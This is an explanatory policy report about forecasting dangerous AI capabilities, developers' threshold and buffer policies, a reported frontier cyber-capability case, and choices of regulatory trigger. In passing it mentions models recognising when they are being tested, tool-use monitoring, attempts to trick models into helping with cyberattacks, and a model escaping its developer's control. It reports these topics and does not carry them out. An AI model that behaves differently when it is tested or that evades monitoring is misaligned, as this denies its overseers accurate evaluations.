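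*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) offers a simpler way to forecast the timing. It fits a formula that predicts when induction heads form from the batch size (how much text the model processes per step) and the context length (how much it can read at once). By this formula, doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps needed by about 28%. A developer can calculate the predicted timing before training starts, but it is the same for all 30 of Howe's runs. The actual timing varied by a factor of only 1.31 across those runs, so a single good estimate would have been within about 15% for every run. The precursor made the forecast more precise, but a developer who had trained the same kind of model before would already have had a rough estimate.

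With the forecasting rule fixed in advance, the intervals also held up in two unfamiliar settings, covering 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 in a different language. But when Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and ability became 2.27 times as long, so a fixed lead of 975 steps would have been badly wrong. A proportional rule worked better. The ability usually arrived at about 1.19 times the alarm step, so an alarm at step 5,500 would point to about step 6,550. In a further test with a new learning rate, the ability arrived within the predicted range in all five runs.

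The most informative test was designed to make the alarm fail. Howe built a language in which knowing the previous token helped even a model that never learned to copy, then trained ten models that couldn't learn to copy. The simple alarm, which checked only for a circuit, went off in all ten. An alarm that also required early signs of copying behaviour produced no false alarms in these runs, and in models that could learn to copy, it went off a median of 1,900 steps before the ability appeared. In this language, at least, the alarm had to check for both the circuit and the behaviour.

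### What should an alarm report?

An alarm's lead time is of little use without its false-alarm rate, since an alarm that always goes off at the first step has the longest possible lead time. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires runs in which the ability never develops. Howe produced 33 such runs by removing the repetition from the training text or by using models with too few layers. The combined alarm did not go off in any of them, though this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

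Even a 9% false-alarm rate could be too high. Suppose 5 of 100 training runs produce a dangerous skill, and the alarm detects all five but also goes off in 9% of the other 95. About 9 of its 14 alarms would then be false. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Barez and colleagues give the example of forecasters who predict whether a model will memorise a particular passage of its training data. These forecasters accept false alarms because a false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, while a missed case can mean training a full model that leaks the passage.

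Researchers should also give each alarm a range of dates, measure how accurate that range is, and test the alarm on runs they didn't use to design it. Another of Howe's alarms appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning in a different set of experiments, but it produced false alarms on new runs. It had mostly been detecting changes Howe made to the training method.

| Forecast | Lead | False alarms | Uncertainty | Test on unseen cases |
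|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 coding score | 1,000× compute | Not measured | No interval reported | Prediction recorded before training ended |
| Snell and colleagues | 1.9× to 4.3× compute | Not measured, since all four abilities did appear | 90% ranges, some badly wrong | Larger models that already existed |
| Howe | 975 steps with the simple alarm | Simple alarm 10 of 10 in the difficult language; combined alarm 0 of 33 | 15 of 15 intervals correct | Three tests with the rule fixed in advance |

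In 2023, OpenAI said that it planned to record predictions for various capabilities before large training runs began, and that it hoped other developers would do the same. A public record of such predictions, including any in which the predicted ability didn't appear, would show how often they come true in frontier models.

### From copying to network intrusion

Tarn's pre-training takes four months. If an alarm gave the same proportional warning as Howe's, Tarn would have just under three weeks' notice if the dangerous skill appeared at the very end of the run, and about ten days' if it appeared halfway through. That is far too short to build a safeguard that takes nine months, but Tarn could pause the run, improve the security of the weights, or arrange harder tests.

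To get even this much warning, Tarn would need to know what to look for. Researchers found the precursor to copying by studying models that could already copy. If no model can yet break into a company network, there is no finished mechanism to trace back to its precursors. Tarn could look for the precursors of single steps instead, such as finding a software flaw, but an intrusion also depends on choosing the steps well and recovering from mistakes. There may also be no single circuit to find. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which many attention heads changed gradually and together produced a sudden improvement.

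The alarm would also be hard to calibrate. Howe could train dozens of models to learn when it goes off and how often it is wrong, but a frontier developer usually trains only one model of a given size. At the 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a second run of 2.7 × 10^26 would cost about $190 million. Tarn could calibrate the alarm on small models, but would then have to assume that the timing carries over to a much larger one. Howe found in other experiments that an alarm with few false positives under familiar conditions could give no advance warning when the training method changed, and developers change their methods with almost every generation of models.

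The forecasts from small models and from precursors also concern pre-training, but Tarn's testers first saw a complete network intrusion in month 26, during post-training. An alarm for the pre-training run might have detected some of the necessary skills, but it couldn't have shown whether reinforcement learning would later turn them into a working attack.

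## How much warning have developers' own capability thresholds given?

Nobody can safely check whether a model would help a criminal take over a real company's network or build a real weapon, so AI developers test for something easier and try to give early warning. In cybersecurity, the best-documented case, about six months passed between OpenAI's first model at the lower of its two capability thresholds and the first sign that another model might have reached the higher one. OpenAI began to release that model less than four weeks later.

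### From a danger to an alarm

Developers begin with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how, and which difficult step the AI would make easier. For the fictional company Tarn, the threat might be a criminal with little training who breaks into an ordinary company's network and locks its files. Tarn's testers might choose a simulated company network and exercises in finding software flaws as proxies for this attack. They might set the danger level at taking over the whole simulated network without help, and the alarm lower, at completing half the steps. The margin between the two is the safety buffer. Developers also need to repeat the tests on a schedule, because a reassuring result soon goes out of date.

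Google DeepMind (2024) built its policy around this design. It calls the danger levels "Critical Capability Levels" and promises to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reaches one. If an evaluation gives a warning before the safeguards are ready, Google DeepMind would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. More tests may be sensible if the first evaluation was crude, but this option also lets a developer respond to a warning without slowing down.

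### How much time does a buffer buy?

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's original 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that a warning should come while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). From October 2024, Anthropic had to repeat its full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements.

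Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year, with fivefold growth in training compute and threefold progress in algorithms. The time it takes to grow by a factor F is

months = 12 × ln F ÷ ln 15.

A fourfold rise takes 6.1 months, so tests are due about twice a year. A sixfold rise takes 7.9 months. If a test takes place just as a model reaches the alarm level, the developer has the full 7.9 months to prepare. But if the model was just below the alarm level at one test, a fourfold rise has already happened by the next, and the remaining 1.5-fold rise leaves the developer only 1.8 months.

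Faster algorithmic progress shortens all these times. The table uses three of the estimates of algorithmic progress given earlier and keeps the growth in training compute at fivefold.

| Yearly progress in algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time between tests (fourfold rise) | Whole buffer (sixfold rise) | Shortest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 6.1 months | 7.9 months | 1.8 months |
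| 6× | 30× | 4.9 months | 6.3 months | 1.4 months |
| 10× | 50× | 4.3 months | 5.5 months | 1.2 months |

If a developer tested every six months regardless of compute, a model at the fastest of these rates would improve sevenfold between tests. It could pass both the alarm and the danger level before the next test.

Gains after pre-training can use up the buffer even faster. In the range that Heim and Koessler cited, the smallest gain, fivefold, would leave only a factor of 1.2 of the buffer, and the largest, twentyfold, would be more than three times the buffer. The calculation also assumes steady growth, but a company that trains one large model a year moves up in a single jump. It can run the intermediate tests only if it stops to examine unfinished versions of the model.

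In practice, Anthropic couldn't establish that its buffer existed. Anthropic (2026) reports that a review of its first year under the policy found that its tests in one domain hadn't been designed to show a sixfold margin, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions instead. The latest round of tests had also finished three days after the three-month deadline then in force. That delay hardly matters, but without a confirmed buffer nobody could say how long a reassuring test result would stay valid.

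Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 and doubled the allowance for post-training improvements from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced its teams to run frequent tests when they could have been improving them. A poor test every three months may give less warning than a good one every six. But at 15-fold growth, the longer interval cuts the shortest warning a sixfold buffer could give from 4.9 months to 1.9.

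### Tests that miss part of a model's ability

A buffer also has to cover mistakes in the test. Elicitation means getting a model to show everything it can do, with good instructions, suitable tools and enough attempts. If testers do this badly, they will underestimate the model.

Suppose Tarn's model succeeds at an intrusion exercise in 10% of attempts, and the alarm goes off at 50%. The model is far below the alarm if it gets one attempt per exercise, but if it gets ten independent attempts and a computer picks out any that worked, its success rate is about 65%. A real intruder could also use this technique, which is called best-of-N.

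Some of Anthropic's tests in 2024 left out best-of-N or chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. Anthropic considered it unlikely that the tests had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities, and it began to track such gaps. But even a moderate underestimate shortens the warning time. If better elicitation is worth a threefold increase in effective compute, a sixfold buffer is only twofold, which lasts about three months when effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

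The 2023 policy specified elicitation using 1% of compute. Since October 2024, the rule has been to match the effort that potential attackers would make. That is a better standard in principle, because attackers decide how hard to try, but it is much harder for an outsider to check than a percentage. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the older policy's plan for a model found after release to be more capable than the tests had shown. Anthropic would have stopped offering the model to new customers, but expected that the buffer would usually make it unnecessary to withdraw it from existing ones, which was reasonable only if the buffer existed.

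Evaluations can also be wrong when a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may do this more often than the company believes.

### What developers promise to do

Anthropic's original policy was an if-then commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if its safeguards weren't adequate before it reached the next capability level. The policy left the higher levels for later, which Anthropic compared to "building the airplane while flying it". In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

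The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Under the current version, from July 2026, Anthropic commits to delays in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The first is when Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, and that commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match. It can still choose to pause in other cases.

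Anthropic has also changed its schedule and now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it determines that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so a slow internal assessment delays the public warning without breaking the rule.

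One of the new thresholds is also hard to recognise in time. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, plausibly because of automation. Its example of doubling is a year in which effective compute grows 81-fold instead of the baseline ninefold. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, which is just below the threshold if METR's measure is the right one to use, and the range around that estimate extends well above it. Anthropic would also have to notice the doubling while it was happening, and by then much of the acceleration that the threshold should warn of would already be under way. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

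OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. OpenAI won't release a model that reaches the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's rules also call for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. When the framework came out in April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the company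 hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards during normal model development, before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but finds that the policy still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

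Some developers have no testing schedule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies cover how often to test. Cohere, xAI and Nvidia are not among them, though their policies cover accountability.

### The GPT-6 Astra case

OpenAI first treated a model it was launching as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In early August, it spent a few days testing the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

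| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | First launch of a model treated as High |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical for Astra |
| 18 August | It reports a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts a large reinforcement-learning run |
| 1 September | It designates Astra as Critical |
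| 3 September | It begins to release Astra |

After the first announcement, OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also began to monitor every use of Astra that involved tools. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

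The company also used the time to get better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that test uses published flaws, which the model might have seen in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases the Critical designation on these results.

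The safeguards improved in the meantime. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's other safeguards would have to catch the rest, about one in 12. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

The alarm therefore gave 27 days' notice of the release. It probably gave no notice of the capability, because the model that triggered the alarm was the one OpenAI later designated as Critical, and it may well have had the ability already when the tests began. The February rating was a more useful warning. It came six months before the alarm, and OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch after that. But no one could infer from a High rating whether Critical was six months or three years away.

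OpenAI might also have slowed down without any threshold. Its two-week training pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol but not Astra. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, the level at which its framework requires safeguards against severe harm before release. The harm happened during testing, so the level that would have required those safeguards by then was set too high for this danger.

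It is also unclear whether the rule on halting development ever constrained OpenAI. On a strict reading, if OpenAI had designated Astra Critical on 7 August, it would have had to stop all work on Astra until it had specified the safeguards. Because it said only that it couldn't rule Critical out, it could continue the work that met its new controls. It restarted the large training run four days before it later designated Astra Critical. It may well have had adequate safeguards by then, but it announced the designation and its judgment that the safeguards were sufficient for release together, so outsiders can't tell what it would have done if the safeguards hadn't been ready.

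### Eight months for one biology trial

OpenAI could warn about Astra after a few days of tests, but human trials in biology take much longer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that resemble the steps for recreating a virus from its genetic code. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet.

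Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

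This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists. It doesn't show whether they gave a smaller but still worrying amount of help, because the range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. The main result depends on four people in one group and five in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the completion rate from 5% to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as this one had. This trial also couldn't measure how AI affects people who already have laboratory training.

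The results came out in February 2026, eight months after the trial began. At METR's doubling times of 89 to 131 days, models' time horizons on software tasks would have grown about four- to sevenfold in that time. Skill in biology may have improved more slowly. Even so, a regulator who read the paper when it came out would have learned about the previous summer's models and had to guess about the current ones.

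### Acting without proof

A developer that waits for the results of a trial like this leaves a possibly dangerous model under weaker safeguards in the meantime. Developers have therefore started to act when they can't rule a capability out. In June 2025, the month the trial started, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology. Anthropic's 2024 policy had already required the company to show that a model was far enough from each threshold, so an inconclusive result would count against the model.

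The case for adding safeguards before a trial is finished is the same as for any early precaution. Suppose the safeguards cost 2 units a month, and an unprotected model above the threshold would do 10 units of harm a month. Over an eight-month trial, the safeguards would cost 16 units. Waiting for the result would lead to no harm if the model is below the threshold and 80 units if it is above. Acting at once is better if the chance that the model is above the threshold is more than 20%, assuming the safeguards prevent all the harm. Few tests could bring the estimated chance below 20% for a model that does well on every proxy.

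Acting early has considerable drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the inference it monitors, and reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. The safeguards also sometimes slow down or stop users' legitimate work, including defensive security work.

These burdens also tend to become permanent, because a developer that can't rule out a capability in one model is unlikely to be able to rule it out in a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Because of this difficulty, it had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether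 or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a sensible response to doubt, but it means that the threshold no longer determines when the work starts.

OpenAI now has a related problem in cybersecurity, because it has no level above Critical. By late October 2026 it had released GPT-6.1 Terra, which it also rated Critical, at half the price of the previous Terra model. Under the April 2025 framework, which Help Net Security still described, a later model ten times better than Astra at breaking into networks would get the same rating. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model has to pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. OpenAI can at least use these reviews to set stricter conditions for a more dangerous model when it has the same rating as the last one.

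## Should rules attach to something other than training compute?

OpenAI's strictest safeguards depend on what a model can do. The EU's duty to notify depends on training compute, and California's heavier duties depend on both training compute and the developer's revenue. Legislators could choose several other triggers, or combine them.

The table compares seven things that rules could attach to. Its dates refer to Tarn, the fictional company that settles its planned compute in month 14, starts training in month 20, discovers in month 26 that its model can break into company networks, and releases the model in month 30.

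| Trigger | When a regulator could know | Who can check it | Link to danger | Easy way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of training compute | Month 14 | An auditor with the developer's records; a cloud provider, roughly | Loose, and getting looser | Distil a stronger model, or use more compute per answer |
| Compute relative to the largest run so far | Month 14, if the regulator has published the current line | The same people, if they also know the size of the largest run | Loose; mainly picks out the leaders | Wait until rivals' runs have raised the line |
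| Effective compute | Month 14 as a forecast, month 24 as a measurement | An auditor who understands the training methods | Somewhat closer | Understate the gain from new methods |
| Cheap benchmark scores | From month 20, on unfinished versions | Anyone with access to the model | Fair for general ability, poor for a single skill | Test the model badly |
| Full capability evaluation | Month 26 or later | A few specialist teams | The closest of the seven | Postpone the test |
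| Developer's revenue or research spending | Before month 0 | Financial auditors | Very loose; doesn't single out any model | Divide the work between companies |
| Number of users | After month 30 | The company, and roughly anyone who measures web traffic | Shows how many people a fault could reach | Publish the weights, so that nobody can count users |

A rule could instead use effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, but the regulator would have to choose the size of the adjustment. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP for a training run two years after the base date. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the run's effective compute is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and if they improve tenfold a year, it is 2 × 10^26. Both rates are within the range of published estimates. With a threshold of 10^26, the regulator's choice between them would decide whether the rule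 applies to the developer.

Cheap benchmarks have a different weakness, because a developer that wants to escape a rule has a reason to test carelessly. Companies normally want high scores to help sell a model, but nothing would offset the incentive to test carelessly if the model stayed in-house.

User numbers are a sensible trigger for rules about harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice to millions of people. They are nearly useless for network intrusion, because an intruder needs only one copy of the model. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was never released, so it had no public users.

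### How many models will each line capture?

A regulator also has to handle however many models a trigger selects. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast this number up to 2028, both for fixed compute thresholds and for thresholds set relative to the largest training run.

Kumar and Manning start with the growth in total AI compute. Historical data on training suggested that it grows 6.3-fold a year, while a separate analysis of chip supply and investment suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a combined estimate of about 4.1-fold. They then assume that developers use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for release in 2027 and 2028.

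The next step is to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of it, and models 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest used about 9%. Kumar and Manning assume that the split stays close to this. They let the largest run use between 5% and 50% of the year's total, fill each size range with models until its share runs out, and repeat the calculation 1,000 times with different values.

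Suppose developers use 10^28 FLOP for training in one year, including 2 × 10^27 for the largest run. Suppose also that the models within a factor of ten of the largest use 9 × 10^27 FLOP in total and average 7.5 × 10^26 each, so there are 12 of them. If every run is four times as large the following year, there are still 12 models within a factor of ten of the largest, but more of the smaller models exceed any fixed compute threshold.

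The forecast follows this pattern. The table shows the medians.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total so far | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total so far | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total so far | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

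The figure of 165 counts every model ever released above the line, while 15 counts only one year's, so the two can't be compared directly. The medians for 10^25 imply about 48 new models in 2028, roughly three times as many as a relative threshold would capture. That is still a serious difference for an office like the Commission's evaluation unit, which had 36 staff in the summer of 2026, fewer than one for each new model.

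When Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, its 90% ranges contained every actual count. This is limited support, because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes those years. Their database also leaves out obscure models, so the true numbers are probably higher, especially far below the frontier. The counts also differ from the number of models covered by EU law, since some developers never offer their models in Europe, and some companies that modify a model may take on duties of their own.

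Somebody has to publish the current value of a relative threshold. In Kumar and Manning's illustration, a regulator would take the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period and cover any model trained in that period that is at least a tenth as large. A developer could then look up the threshold before planning a training run. But the regulator has to know the size of the largest run, and a rival developer may keep that secret, or the run may have taken place in another country.

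The harder objection is that a model doesn't become safer because someone else has trained a bigger one. If the largest run is 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^26, and Tarn's planned run of 2.7 × 10^26 is above it. If the largest run is five times bigger a year later, the threshold rises to 10^27 and another run of Tarn's size falls below it, even though a year of better methods would make the second model more capable than the first.

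Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier. The frontier view has some merit, because testers have already studied the abilities of older models, and defenders can use the newest models against attackers who have weaker ones. That defense works reasonably well for software flaws that companies can fix within months, but badly for biological weapons, because defenders with a better model still need time to produce a vaccine.

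### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating the developer instead of the model. This approach would give regulators early notice, because they can identify a large AI company from its accounts before it has leased a data centre or planned a training run.

Much of what makes an AI company safe or dangerous is also company-wide. Tarn has one security team, one set of people who can stop a test, and one policy on what its staff may do with unreleased models. A law that covers Tarn can require good practice in all of these without anyone having to decide whether a given model has passed 10^25 FLOP or whether Tarn means to sell it. Such a law would have covered OpenAI's research model as easily as its public ones. Developer-based rules would also keep working despite the changes that have weakened compute thresholds, because a company's size doesn't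 depend on whether it improves a model through pre-training, reinforcement learning or longer answers.

But the trigger doesn't identify which run the regulator should worry about. If Tarn trains 50 models in a year, the trigger shows only that Tarn is large. The regulator still needs the compute figures, or some other information about each model, to decide which ones to test.

Thresholds based on revenue and spending can also miss small developers that train very large models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. The framework would cover only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. The computation for Tarn's run would cost about $190 million at 2024 prices. If Tarn is a young company with rich investors and no products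 yet, it could train that model every year and stay well below both limits.

LawAI, a legal think tank, prefers compute thresholds for now, combined with other measures. In its comments on the draft of California's expert report, it argues that a threshold should be clear, measurable, verifiable and correlated with the risk, and that compute meets these conditions best. It adds that updating may be the most important part of any AI policy, because without it a law may soon stop covering what it was meant to cover. Dollar thresholds need updating too, since revenue of $500 million may identify a handful of AI companies today and a hundred ordinary software firms in five years.

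Security, whistleblower protection and control over internal tests are sensible duties for a company, and they don't depend on predictions about a particular model. Rules about when to test and what to hold back serve a different need, because those decisions require such predictions.

### A classified test of hacking ability

The United States federal government has instead chosen a trigger close to the danger, a model's cyber capabilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The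 director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies had 60 days, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 August.

Developers' participation under the order is voluntary. They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and they can help choose which partners get it early. The order states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for developing or releasing a model.

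A rule based on such a test could be much more accurate than one based on compute. It would cover an efficient model with an ordinary training budget if that model can break into networks, but not an enormous model that is only good at translation. A regulator wouldn't need to guess how compute affects loss and how loss affects ability, because the test measures something near the ability itself. Keeping the test secret also makes it harder for developers to train models on the questions, and such training is a common reason to distrust public benchmarks.

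However, a developer can calculate its training compute but not its score on a secret test, so it can't plan for the result. Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from finding out how often the test is wrong, or whether a model avoided designation because it was weak or because the agencies had raised the threshold.

Tarn's case illustrates the loss in notice. Suppose Tarn plans to give trusted partners access in month 29. Under the 30-day arrangement, the government would get the model in month 28 at the earliest, 14 months after Tarn's engineers settled the compute. If officials then find that hospitals need better defences, which take nine months to install, the hospitals won't have them until month 37. Tarn could ask for a determination sooner, since the order allows this for models under development, but an unfinished model may not yet have the ability. In month 23, Tarn's model could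 carry out only single steps of an intrusion.

The government also has no routine way to learn which developers to approach. The reports on planned training under President Biden's revoked order would have provided a list. A classified test is a good second stage, but there is no first stage to identify the developers. The test also covers only cyberattacks, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to that limit almost immediately. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted compulsory tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well.

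Even a secret threshold is more predictable than a blunter tool the US government has used. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that in June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

### Where should the line be?

The debate in the EU is mostly about how high to set the training compute threshold. Officials can raise or lower it from 10^25 FLOP, and Erben and colleagues want it raised to 10^26 to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

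Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 and 81 at the end of 2028. Their median for models above 10^25 FLOP is 77 in 2026. If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, the new threshold would therefore cover about as many models within two years as the old one did, and the Commission would have to raise it again. This is a reason to put a schedule for revisions into the law, or to use a relative threshold, rather than search for the correct number.

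The American dispute has been much angrier. In October 2026, Anthropic privately showed members of Congress a draft of a federal safety bill. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, attacked it on X on 17 October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But he said that the draft set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

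The argument resumed on 30 November, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems improving AI, and pacing the frontier. Sacks objected the same day that leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large companies could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* quotes his example of a start-up that fine-tunes an open model trained with 10^25 FLOP and "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". He called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that a company had shaped the rules to hurt its competitors.

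Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. If his figure of 10^27 is accurate, a training run at the proposed threshold uses 1% as much compute as a leading one. Fixed compliance costs also take a larger share of a small firm's budget. A cost of $2 million a year would be 0.2% of a $1 billion research budget and 20% of a $10 million one.

His example of the start-up is less convincing. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in its June framework, which covers a company only if it is rich and trains very large models. If the bill keeps both conditions, a start-up with $10 million wouldn't be covered, whatever it fine-tunes. If the bill has dropped the financial condition, Congress could restore it or copy the EU's limit for modified models, which is a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is 3.3 × 10^24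 FLOP, or about $2.3 million of computation at 2024 prices, and few start-ups spend that much on fine-tuning.

Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP would create a worse problem, because a threshold at the frontier would miss any leading developer that found a way to train with slightly less compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that only two models will be above it at the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than a tenth of 10^27 FLOP, and that the open model Kimi K2.5, which scored almost as well, used less than a hundredth.

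Much of the disagreement goes away when the choice of threshold is treated separately from the duties it triggers. It is reasonable to ask a developer who trains a model with 10^25 operations for a one-page notice and a few automated tests, but not for months of expert evaluation. Sacks's complaint is strong against a bill that imposes every duty at once. Neither side gains much by arguing only about where to set the threshold. Both also have interests in the outcome. Anthropic, for example, would have to follow the rules it is drafting and would compete with the firms those rules cover or exempt.

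The two had already clashed in August. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answered Sacks's comparison with America's vehicle-licensing offices by pointing out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it doesn't help decide how large a model must be before a regulator examines it.

### A crude filter, then exact tests

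Most serious proposals now combine triggers. In Anthropic's draft bill, for example, the size of the developer and its models would determine who has to run tests and publish safety plans. Outside evaluators would examine those companies regularly and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could ask a federal judge to halt a model.

The last stage of the draft has a very high threshold. Baker Botts reports that the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster that would cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This is a risk threshold, which Koessler and colleagues advised against relying on alone. If Tarn's model can break into ordinary company networks, a judge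 would have to predict who will use it, against whom, and what losses will result. Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic agreed to change it.

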